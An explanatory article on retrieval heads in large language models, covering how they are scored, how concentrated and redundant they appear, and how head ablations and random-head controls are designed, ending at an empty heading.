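# Retrieval heads in large language models: how concentrated and how redundant they are

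## What is a retrieval head, and what would concentration and redundancy mean?

A retrieval head is an attention head that carries information from the relevant place in a prompt to the model's answer. Attention heads are small components of transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). In models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral), they traced the ability to repeat a fact from a long text largely to about one attention head in twenty. When they switched those heads off, the models still wrote fluent English but got the fact wrong.

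Concentration is the degree to which retrieval is confined to a few heads. Redundancy means that more heads can do retrieval than are needed. A model can have both. For example, it might do all its retrieval with thirty heads out of a thousand, when any ten of those thirty would be enough. Another model might spread retrieval over five hundred heads and need all of them.

### The anatomy of a head

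A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It picks a token with a high logit, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer in terms that research on retrieval still uses. Each position in the text has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The smaller models that Wu and colleagues tested each have about a thousand heads across all their layers.

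Each head has two halves. The query-key half determines where the head reads: it compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to that point, and turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one. The output-value half determines what the head writes. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, aᵢⱼ the weight that position i places on position j, and M the matrix that the head learned for its output-value half, then the head adds

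hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

to the stream at position i. The weights come from one half and the matrix from the other, so two heads can read the same word and write quite different things.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, show how a head's attention can differ from its effect on the answer. In their illustration, a text connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". One head places a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another places only 0.08 there and raises that logit by 1.3. Ranking the two by attention would wrongly favor the first head.

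Most current large models use grouped-query attention, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes. *GQA* (2023) introduced this method to save memory by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. In such a model, a "head" usually means a query head. Heads in the same group can still read from different places because each has its own queries.

Because the outputs of a layer's heads are added together, an experimenter can remove, or ablate, one head by deleting its term from the sum or replacing it with an uninformative value. The other heads in that layer compute exactly what they did before, but later layers receive a changed stream. Additivity also makes duplication easy, since two heads can write the same thing. Elhage and colleagues warned that a head may give a token zero weight only because another head attends to that token and does the same job.

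### The needle test

The usual test of retrieval is to hide a short fact, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, the haystack, and ask the model for it. Greg Kamradt published the test in 2023. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives a formal version, in which the tester inserts the answer at a random place among passages unrelated to the answer or the question, and the model passes if it outputs the answer. One common needle is a sentence that names eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Wu and colleagues tested their needles at twenty haystack lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and at ten depths within each.

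A model can also answer a question from its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, it can complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" without a document. A test of retrieval has to rule this out, so Wu and colleagues chose needles that the model could not have known and checked its outputs by hand. When they masked the retrieval heads, the model recommended a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge, presumably because of what it had learned about San Francisco in training. Gema and colleagues likewise found that ablating their top-ranked heads destroyed retrieval but left the models able to name the country Paris belongs to and add two numbers.

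The sandwich needle tests literal copying, while the Yuki question tests something looser because the word that leads to the answer differs from the answer itself. The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues suits copying because it is the share of answer tokens for which a head's strongest attention falls on the same token inside the needle. *DySCO* (2026) instead adopts a method that selects heads by how much attention runs from the question to the relevant context. Whether a head counts as a retrieval head therefore depends on the score and the cut-off, and a different score may give a different list.

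### Induction heads

Retrieval heads are related to induction heads, which were identified earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. These heads continue a repeated pattern: if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the logit of B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position some information about the previous token. The induction head, in the later layer, uses that information to find the position after the earlier A, attends to it and copies the token there. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where only the repetition can help with prediction. They also proposed that induction heads account for most of what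 large models learn from their prompts, but acknowledged that their evidence for this was causal in small models and correlational in large ones.

An induction head responds to a local repeat, whereas a retrieval head responds to a question and fetches the span it calls for from anywhere in the text. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that the two kinds of head need not coincide. On a literal needle test, however, they can be hard to tell apart. Once the output has reached "eat a", an induction head could match those words in the needle, attend to "sandwich" and copy it, which would earn it full credit in the retrieval score.

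Models copy text in more than one way. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy token by token from those that copy the meaning of whole words. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Similarly, a model that lost the heads that recite a needle might still convey the needle's content, but a test that requires exact wording would count this as a failure.

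A head with one label can also score high on the measure for another. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task set by the prompt. The two lists shared no heads in seven of twelve models, but in most models the heads on one list scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure. Heads just below a cut-off may well perform some of the same function as those above it, so they are the first place to look for replacements.

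### Four claims about "a few heads"

The statement that a few heads do the retrieval can mean any of the following:

- Scores are concentrated. A few heads score high on some measure of retrieval and the rest score low.
- The top heads are necessary as a group. Retrieval fails when an experimenter removes them all.
- The top heads are sufficient. Retrieval survives when only these heads can reach distant text.
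- No other heads could replace them.

Concentration of scores is measured without disabling any heads. Scores can be concentrated in heads that contribute little, such as the head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing useful.

Testing necessity and testing sufficiency require different interventions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that ablation mostly tests whether a component is required and leaves open whether it is the complete explanation. Sufficiency is also weaker here than the word suggests, because all the other heads still process nearby text and the feed-forward networks stay intact. Both claims become easier to satisfy as the set grows, and the set of all heads is trivially necessary and sufficient. Either claim therefore means little without the number of heads, and a necessity claim also needs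 a comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

A model may need a group of heads even if it can do without any one of them. Gema and colleagues interpret their results this way, as evidence that a set of heads has a causal effect collectively, without claiming that each head matters on its own. Wu and colleagues report that when they masked only some of the retrieval heads, the others still copied part of the needle, such as its mention of a sandwich but not of a park.

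Irreplaceability is the hardest of the four to establish. If retrieval fails when the whole group is ablated, then the heads outside the group did not compensate in that model, on those prompts. They might still compensate if only half the group were ablated. Later layers can also offset some of the damage (self-repair), and further training might move the function to heads that never had it.

### A model with two heads

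The smallest example that shows how these claims differ has two heads, A and B, and no other route to the needle. Either head alone may be enough to deliver the answer, or both may be needed.

| Heads left on | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | correct | correct |
| A only | correct | wrong |
| B only | correct | wrong |
| neither | wrong | wrong |

An experimenter who ablates one head at a time compares the first row with the two rows below it. If either head is enough, ablating A alone or B alone has no measured effect. This doesn't show that the heads are unimportant, because the model fails the task when both are removed. If both are needed, each head seems to carry the entire task, and the two measured effects add up to twice the total performance the model could lose.

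Retrieval fails in either column when both heads are removed at once. The joint test therefore shows that the pair is necessary, but not whether one head could substitute for the other. Testing that also requires the middle rows, where only one head is removed.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat the two columns as an OR gate and an AND gate. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a run on a different prompt. Putting corrupted values into a good run shows which components the model needs to keep its behaviour, and finds both heads of an AND gate but neither head of an OR gate. Putting good values into a corrupted run shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour, and finds both heads of an OR gate but neither head of an AND gate. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes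 the same point about redundancy, that restoring good values picks out components that suffice even where the model could do without them.

Both gates have counterparts in real models. The two-head induction mechanism is close to an AND gate, because the later head cannot find its target without information from the earlier one. Backup heads, which take over a task when the usual head is missing, are close to an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda add that backup tends to be lossy, so removing one head usually has a reduced effect, whereas in an ideal OR gate it would have none.

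An experimenter can test every combination of two heads, but a thousand heads form about half a million pairs, not counting larger sets, so in practice researchers rank the heads by some score and remove them in that order. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this early on in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, using an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early language model with 144 heads. They first removed heads one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder (the part that processes the source sentence) made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved.

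Removing many heads together hurt the model more than those results would suggest if they simply added up. They would imply that about nine tenths of the encoder's heads could be removed without loss, but with a fifth of its encoder self-attention heads left, the model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, was around 30, against 36 for the intact model. When Michel and colleagues pruned across the whole network, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. Kadem and Zheng cite the same paper for a figure of 70 to 90% in BERT, far above the 40% it reports for joint removal. The translation model was most sensitive to removing heads that attend from the output back to the source sentence, probably the nearest thing in that architecture to retrieval from a prompt.

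Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned much further, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian model with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU. Heads with a recognisable job, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, were the last to go. But they kept training the encoder as they pruned it, and some functions moved to the remaining heads, so that heads that had tracked position began to track syntax too. Their result therefore shows how few heads a model can manage with when it can adapt. Michel and colleagues ran a harsher test by removing heads without any further training, and the ablation experiments on retrieval heads do the same.

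## How are retrieval heads found, and how unevenly is retrieval spread over them?

Researchers find retrieval heads by scoring every head in a model on some task and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Most of this work starts from the score that Wu and colleagues proposed, which measures how often a head appears to copy text from the needle into the answer.

### The retrieval score

A head counts as copying a token if, as the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. If k is the needle and g is the set of tokens that a head copies in this way, then

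retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

which is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copied.

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", each word counts as one token, and the model recites all ten. A head whose largest attention weight falls on the right word every time except at "sunny" scores 0.9. A head that does this only for "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2. A head whose largest weight always falls one word behind, on "a" while the model writes "sandwich", scores zero, although it attends to the needle throughout.

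A head would also score zero if it put 40% of its attention on the right word and 45% on the first token of the prompt. This could easily happen, because heads often put much of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Wu and colleagues saw their retrieval heads do this when the model made up an answer. A score of zero therefore means that the right token never got the most attention from that head, but the head may still have taken some information from the needle.

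### How the scores are spread

Wu and colleagues ran 600 tests per model, using three needles, each with its own question and haystack, at twenty lengths and ten depths. A head's final score is its average over all 600 tests. They called a head a retrieval head if this score was above 0.1, meaning that on average it copied more than one needle token in ten.

The scores were very uneven. Depending on the model, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and another 25% to 52% scored between zero and 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% scored higher, which is 31 to 61 heads in a model with 1,024. The average score settled after a few tests, so more haystacks would probably not have changed the results. More needles might have changed them, because tests with only three could easily miss a head that specialises in dates or numbers, for example.

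Heads with the same average score can also behave differently. If one head copies the same three words of a ten-word needle in every test, and another copies the entire needle in three tests out of ten and nothing in the rest, both average 0.3. To distinguish such heads, Wu and colleagues recorded activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It is 1 for the first head and 0.3 for the second.

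By this measure, 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K (Llama 2 trained further on long texts) were active in every test, as were 36 in Yi-6B-200K. The paper's introduction gives 13 for the Llama model. The weaker heads were active only in some contexts, and some responded only to particular phrases such as "in Dolores Park".

Newer counts are similar or slightly higher. In June 2026, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* reported the following for four models with seven to eight billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024:

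| Model | Heads above 0.1 | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 8.5% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 3% to 6% from 2024, because the later paper uses a quicker test. It checks whether a head's largest attention weight falls anywhere in the needle when the answer begins. This is looser than the original score because the head does not have to pick out the token the model is about to write, but narrower because it covers only that moment instead of the entire answer. The number of heads found also varied with the text lengths tested, between 81 and 95 for OLMo-2 and between 58 and 64 for Qwen2.5.

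### From a share to an effective number

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of heads with a retrieval score above a cut-off, for example "about one head in twenty". This measure counts a head scoring 0.11 the same as one scoring 0.95. Two models could therefore each have 5% of their heads above the cut-off, even if retrieval depended on two or three of those heads in one model and was spread evenly over fifty in the other.

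Entropy takes account of how much each head does. Count every occasion on which any head copies a token, and let pₕ be the fraction of those occasions that belong to head h, so that the fractions add up to one. The entropy is

S = −Σₕ pₕ ln pₕ

The entropy S is zero if one head does all the copying, and it grows as the copying spreads over more heads. Raising e to the power S gives the effective number of heads, which is how many heads with equal shares of the copying would have the same entropy. Four heads that each do a quarter of the copying have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, and an effective number of 4. If one of the four does 70% and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to 0.94 and the effective number to 2.6, although all four heads still copy.

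Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the figures for such a calculation in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*. They used Wu and colleagues' copying test, but recorded whether each head passed it at each token instead of averaging over the needle. Their needle was a "magic word" made of random characters, which is harder to guess than the sandwich needle, where a model that has just written "Dolores" may be able to guess "Park" without retrieving it.

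For Llama-3.1-8B they report an entropy of 3.8154. Since e to the power 3.8154 is about 45, the model's copying is as spread out as if 45 heads shared it equally. That is 4.4% of its 1,024 heads, close to the share that Wu and colleagues found with a cut-off in other models, though nothing guarantees that the two measures agree. (The paper describes pₕ as the probability that a head is active, and those probabilities would add up to far more than one. But its own baseline, in which twenty equally used heads have an entropy of ln 20, works only if pₕ is a share of the total.)

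### Few heads per token, many heads overall

The effective number falls between two very different counts that Lin and colleagues also give. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying on an average token, while 238 different heads, nearly a quarter of the model's heads, copied at least once over the whole run. The pattern is the same in the other models.

| Model | All heads | Active on an average token | Active at least once | Effective number |
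|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 20 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 61 |

The effective numbers in the last column are calculated from the reported entropies. The table leaves out a fifth model, Llama-2-13B, because its reported entropy seems too high given its other figures.

Both counts can be right because the set of active heads changes from token to token. Lin and colleagues compare the sets for successive tokens using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In Llama-3.1-8B it averages 0.28. If the two sets are about the same size, about 44% of the heads that copied one token also copied the next, or five or six out of thirteen. The number of active heads also varies, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 around the mean of 13.

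The figure of 238 includes every head that copied at least one token in the entire run, so a head that copied a single token counts as much as one that copied nearly all of them. Testing more tokens can only raise this total. The effective number, 45, is less sensitive to this because rarely used heads add little to it. The gap between the two numbers suggests that most of the 238 heads were rarely used.

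Lin and colleagues compared the active heads, which change from token to token, with a fixed list of the heads that score highest on average. The Jaccard similarity was 0.35 for the top 20 heads on the list, 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100. They conclude from this decline that the active heads come from a long tail that even a broad fixed list largely misses.

However, the observed Jaccard similarity, 0.1236, is about 95% of the maximum possible. The similarity between a set of 13 heads and a set of 100 cannot exceed 0.13, even if all 13 are among the 100. An estimate from the averages puts eight or nine of the 13 heads active on a typical token in the top 20, about 11 in the top 50, and more than 12 in the top 100. The same estimate for the other models puts at least 90% of the active heads in the top 100.

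A fixed list of 20 heads misses about a third of the copying heads on a typical token in Llama-3.1-8B, so Lin and colleagues are right that such a list is incomplete. But the missing heads mostly rank just below the cut-off. The model seems to use a dozen or so heads at a time from a pool of perhaps a hundred, and very occasionally uses another hundred or more. Lin and colleagues also ran masking experiments, which can test whether the pool could do without the heads active at a given moment.

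### Scoring heads by something other than copying

All the figures so far concern copying. A model that answers a question about a contract or a novel rarely copies the relevant sentence, so several groups have proposed detectors that do not depend on matching words.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score heads by how much attention runs from the question to the passages that hold the answer. They call the top heads QRHeads. If q is the set of tokens in the question, D the set of tokens in the relevant passages and aᵢⱼ the weight that token i places on token j, then

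QRscore = (1/|q|) Σᵢ∈q Σⱼ∈D aᵢⱼ

averaged over a set of examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, were enough. The method needs to know which passages are relevant but not what the answer is, and an experimenter can apply it before the model has written a word. It also adds up all the attention on the passage. A head that gives 40% to the right place gets credit for 40%, even if the first token of the prompt gets more.

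A high QRscore is possible for a head that attends heavily to everything that looks relevant, including passages that turn out not to be. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, correct for this by comparing the relevant document with irrelevant ones. Let s⁺ be the attention that a head sends from the question to the relevant document, and sᵢ⁻ the attention it sends to the i-th irrelevant one. The score is

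CoRe = exp(s⁺/t) / [exp(s⁺/t) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/t)]

where t, the temperature, sets how sharply small differences count. Imagine one head that gives 0.30 to the right document and 0.40 to a wrong one, and another that gives 0.10 to the right document and 0.01 to the wrong one. The QRscore ranks the first head higher. With t at 0.1, the value used for Llama, the CoRe scores are 0.27 and 0.71, and the order reverses.

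Tran and colleagues ran this on 1,000 search questions, each with one passage that answers it and 49 chosen to look similar, and kept the top eight heads in each model. They wanted to sort search results by where those heads attend. On one set of questions, the sorting worked best with four heads in Llama-3.1-8B and nine in Mistral-7B, and got worse when they added lower-ranked ones. The attention most useful to an outside sorting program was therefore concentrated in a few heads, but this does not establish that the model itself relies on those heads to answer.

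QRHead and CoRe both measure where a head reads. The detector of Gema and colleagues, called LOCOS (short for logit-contribution scoring), also measures what the head writes. Position j supplies the term aⱼ M xⱼ of the head's output. Let u be the vector that the model uses to convert the residual stream into a logit for the correct answer token. The contribution of position j to that logit is then

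φⱼ = aⱼ · (u · M xⱼ)

The first factor in φ is the head's attention to a position, and the second is how far the head's output from that position points toward the answer. In the "Eiffel Tower" and "Yuki" example, the second factor is near zero for the head that attends more. The other head has an attention of 0.08 and a second factor of about 16, so its φ is about 1.3.

A head might push toward "Yuki" from everywhere in the text, perhaps because it favours names. To remove such heads, Gema and colleagues subtract what an average stretch of the haystack contributes:

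LOCOS = Σ (φⱼ inside the needle) − [n/(N − n)] Σ (φⱼ outside the needle)

Here n is the length of the needle and N the length of the whole text, and the final score is an average over answer tokens and tests. In the paper's made-up example, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. Unlike the other scores, this one can be negative, which happens when the needle contributes less per token than the rest of the text.

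Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the needle. The copying score is nearly useless there, since the best head by that score averaged 0.97 on ordinary needle tests but 0.03 on NoLiMa. Under the usual cut-off of 0.1, a model would appear to have no retrieval heads when the question is worded differently from the needle.

LOCOS treats a head's output as if it went straight to the final logits, a limitation the paper acknowledges. An important head therefore gets a low score if its output becomes useful only after a later feed-forward network transforms it. This simplification also tends to favour heads in late layers, whose output has fewer stages left to pass through.

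### How far the lists agree

These detectors often rank different heads at the very top, whereas they would find roughly the same heads if a model had one well-defined group of retrieval heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of Tran and colleagues' top eight heads was among the top eight from the needle test, and in Mistral-7B two were.

Longer lists agree better. The table gives the number of heads that two equally long lists have in common in Llama-3.1-8B.

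| Lists compared | Top 8 | Top 32 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRe and needle test | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| CoRe and QRHead | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| QRHead and needle test | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Two random lists | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |

The first two rows are counts by Tran and colleagues, and the 1 in the third row comes from comparing the top-eight lists they print. The 8 and the 32 are from Zhang and colleagues. The last row gives the average overlap expected by chance in a model with 1,024 heads. An overlap of 30 out of 64 is far more than chance, so the detectors are picking up something in common. They differ most in which heads they rank highest.

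Tests of the same model also give conflicting results. Tran and colleagues found that 16 of the top 32 CoRe heads are needle-test heads and 27 are QRHeads, so at least 11 heads (16 + 27 − 32) must be on all three lists. But Zhang and colleagues found only 8 heads in common between QRHeads and needle-test heads. The lists in the two papers must therefore differ despite having the same names, probably because Tran and colleagues used search questions to find QRHeads and Zhang and colleagues used chat histories.

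Even two tests meant to measure the same thing can identify different heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* compared its quick test with a stricter one, which follows the attention from each token of the answer back to the needle. The Jaccard similarity between the two resulting lists of heads was 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. If the lists are of equal length, this means they shared about 36% and 64% of their heads, respectively. The paper acknowledges that which heads are identified depends partly on the test, but finds that its main comparisons come out the same with either list.

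Random error does not explain this well, because CoRe's own results are quite reproducible. When Tran and colleagues drew two separate samples of 1,000 questions, an average of 7.3 of the top eight CoRe heads stayed the same. Usually one head near the cut-off was replaced by another with a nearly identical score, and the two behaved similarly from question to question (a correlation of 0.80). When they switched to questions about biomedicine, science, finance or fact-checking, at least six of the eight remained.

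Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching. They copied one head's output at a time from a run with the needle in place into a run with the needle removed or scrambled, and measured how much this raised the correct answer relative to the strongest alternative. The top ten heads from the two methods had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They tried patching on only two models because it takes an extra pass through the model for every head and every test.

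They offer two explanations for the gap, mainly to account for some heads in Gemma's first layer. Those heads may be artefacts of the assumption that a head's output goes straight to the logits. Or they may belong to circuits in which parallel paths make up for the loss of any single head, so that testing one head at a time undercounts them. The second explanation fits ablation better than the test they ran, which patched good values into a bad run. That test misses heads that work only in combination (an AND gate), not heads that can replace one another (an OR gate). If LOCOS correctly identified the heads that patching missed, they are more likely to be ones that work only in combination.

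### Are these "the" retrieval heads?

The methods probably disagree partly because they measure different stages of one process. QRHead and CoRe record attention while the model processes the question, whereas the copying score and LOCOS record what happens as it generates the answer. The positions of the heads loosely fit this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the top eight CoRe heads lie between layers 8 and 14, while the needle-test heads run from layer 5 to layer 27. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the top ten LOCOS heads lie between layers 29 and 34. Perhaps heads in the middle of the network locate the passage and later ones turn it into an answer, but nobody has yet traced this chain from end to end in these models. The late position of the LOCOS heads may also be partly due to the method, although patching also found its top heads in the upper layers.

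Another part comes from ranking heads that are nearly tied. Two detectors can agree on a pool of fifty or a hundred heads and still share none of their top eight, if the differences within the pool are small or depend on the task. The growth in overlap from none of the top eight to 30 of the top 64 fits this explanation. It is also consistent with the pool of about a hundred heads implied by Lin and colleagues' counts.

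Under LOCOS, as under the copying score, a few heads score high and the great majority score close to zero in all six models that Gema and colleagues examined. But it doesn't follow that the high-scoring heads are the ones that do the retrieval. A list of 32 or 50 heads is better described as a sample, chosen by a particular criterion, from a larger group that could arguably be called retrieval heads.

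In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 64 needle-test heads and the top 64 QRHeads share 32 heads. An experiment that removes all the needle-test heads on this list therefore leaves the other 32 QRHeads in place. If the model can still find the needle, those 32 are obvious candidates to explain why.

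## How is a head removed, and what must a random-head control match?

To ablate a head, the experimenter overwrites some of the model's intermediate values as it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Methods differ in which values they overwrite and what they replace them with, and some do more damage than others beyond removing the head.

To see where a head can be cut out, it helps to split its matrix M into two steps. First, a value matrix V compresses the residual stream at each position into a short vector, 128 numbers long in the four models that *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* compared. The head averages these vectors, using its attention weights:

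zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

The layer then joins the z vectors of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, the output projection, to produce the update that it adds to the residual stream. The vector z is therefore the last stage at which each head's output is still separate.

### Ways to switch off a head

The simplest method, zero ablation, sets z to zero, which deletes the head's term from the layer's sum. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) points out that an output of exactly zero never occurred in training. Suppose one number in z is usually about 10, but is 12 when the head has found the needle. Setting it to zero removes the 2 that depended on the needle, but also the 10 that was present on every prompt and that later layers are tuned to. Some of the damage may therefore be unrelated to retrieval.

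Mean ablation replaces z with its average over many prompts. In this example the average would be near 10, so the ablation would remove only the part that depends on the needle. But the average can be a value the head never produces, such as 10 for a head that writes 0 on half of all prompts and 20 on the other half.

Resampling ablation copies z from a run on another prompt, so the head does produce these values, but their combination with the current run's other activations may still be new to the model. If the other prompt has its own needle, the head's output carries information about that needle while the rest of the model processes the current one. A wrong answer could then come from either the misleading information or the missing head. Huang names mean and resampling ablation as natural checks on results from zeroing but runs neither.

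Gema and colleagues intervene earlier, at the query. They replace each head's query at every position with its average over 50 tests, so the question no longer influences where the head attends. The value matrix and output projection stay intact, so the head still writes an output, but this output is a blend of the whole text. If the head's attention becomes roughly uniform, as Gema and colleagues expect, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text gets 0.4% of the weight. A head that normally attends to one or two words would then write an average over thousands, which may be as unusual an input for later layers as a zero.

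However, a fixed query doesn't necessarily make attention uniform, because it can still match some keys better than others. A head that usually attends to the first token would probably still do so. An appendix to the same paper describes the implementation as zeroing the queries instead of averaging them, which would make attention uniform because a zero vector matches every key equally. With either method, the head can no longer use the question to single out the needle.

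A narrower method stops a head from attending to one part of the input. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) study models that answer questions about images. They block chosen heads from attending to the image by subtracting 10,000 from the heads' attention scores for it before the model turns the scores into weights. The heads can still attend to the text, but because each head's weights must sum to one, the weight removed from the image moves to the text. The head's output may then draw more on the text than it normally would.

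If one study breaks retrieval by removing thirty heads and another needs fifty, part of the difference may come from how each study removed them.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Zero ablation is easy to get wrong in code because the head must be zeroed before the output projection mixes it with the others. Suppose a layer has two heads whose z vectors are single numbers, a and b, and the output projection turns them into two channels, a + b and a − b. With a = 3 and b = 1, the layer writes (4, 2). Setting a to zero before the projection removes the first head and gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first channel of the layer's output instead gives (0, 2), which removes neither head, since the second channel still contains both a and b.

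Huang found this error in existing code that nobody had audited, and measured its effects in GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. Each prompt gave four random words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang removed each head in turn, once correctly and once with the faulty method, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of results were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

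A random-head control does not reveal this error, because the same code also removes the random heads. If a detector chose the retrieval heads, the faulty method zeroes a more or less arbitrary slice of the layer's output for both sets, so the results for the two sets will probably not differ. The error is therefore more likely to explain a failure to find an effect than a large gap between retrieval heads and random ones. However, a study that also used the faulty ablation to choose its heads could find a consistent gap and attribute it to the wrong heads.

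Huang's remedy is a short automatic test that runs before the experiment. It checks that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's part of the projection's input, and that the model produces its original output again when the intervention ends.

### What a random-head control can show

A random-head control removes as many heads as the retrieval-head test, but chooses them at random. If the model still finds the needle, the number of heads lost does not by itself explain the damage from removing the retrieval heads. But a set of heads can pass this test and still be incomplete, include heads that contribute nothing, or be replaceable.

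Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, provides an example of an incomplete set. Xu trained the same small model six times, from different random starting points, on children's stories with a secret code planted in some of them, which the model had to repeat later. In one of the six, Xu picked out four heads in the last two layers. Removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, while removing random heads from those layers left it at 52%. The four heads clearly passed the control. Yet removing four heads in the first layer, which Xu had identified in another of the six models, cut accuracy to 25%. The control could not have uncovered these heads because it drew only from the last two layers. (A summary elsewhere in the paper describes such swaps between models as harmless, which does not fit this result.)

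In Xu's experiments with a GPT-2-style model of 124 million parameters, removing six heads cut accuracy on a repetition task from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads in the same layers cut it to 10.6%. But when Xu removed the six one at a time, three of the removals lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point each. The set may therefore include heads that contribute little, or other heads may compensate when one of these three is removed. Comparing the whole set with random heads cannot show which explanation is right.

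Even if removing the random heads does no harm, those heads may still be able to retrieve, because they are removed while the retrieval heads are still working. In the two-head model where either head is enough, removing B has no effect as long as A is on, so B would look like an ideal control. Self-repair can hide a head's importance in the same way.

Finally, removing a set of heads might do more damage than removing random heads because the model needs that set for everything. Removing Huang's five top heads lowered log-probability on the copying task by an average of 0.412, against 0.029 for random heads, but it also did considerable damage on an unrelated arithmetic task. Huang therefore subtracted the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying and compared the difference with that for random heads. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun planned in advance.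 The heads matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to copying. Testing for specificity requires a second task, such as the questions about capitals and sums that Gema and colleagues used.

### Which heads may enter the draw

The random heads can come from the whole model or only from outside the set under test. If they come from the whole model, the control will include some retrieval heads. In OLMo-2, where 87 of 1,024 heads are retrieval heads, a random draw of 87 would contain about seven of them. Removing those seven makes the control more harmful and the contrast smaller. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* avoids the problem by drawing only from the other heads.

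Overlap between the random heads and the tested heads matters less when the set is small. Huang's main control draws five heads from all 144, and about one draw in six includes at least one of the five tested heads. A second control draws replacements from the same layers as the tested heads and excludes all five. Three of the tested heads are in the first layer, so Huang also had to make sure that their three replacements were different from one another. Choosing each replacement separately could select the same head twice or replace one tested head with another.

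Many heads just below the cut-off also copy from the needle, so the experimenter must decide whether the control can include them. If the top 30 heads are removed and the control is drawn from all the rest, it may include heads ranked 31 to 100. The top 30 are then being compared with a mixture that contains weaker retrieval heads. Excluding the top 100 from the draw would probably widen the gap between the effects of removing the top 30 and removing the control. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the wider gap would be evidence that retrieval heads differ from other heads, not that the top 30 differ from the next 70.

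### Matching layers

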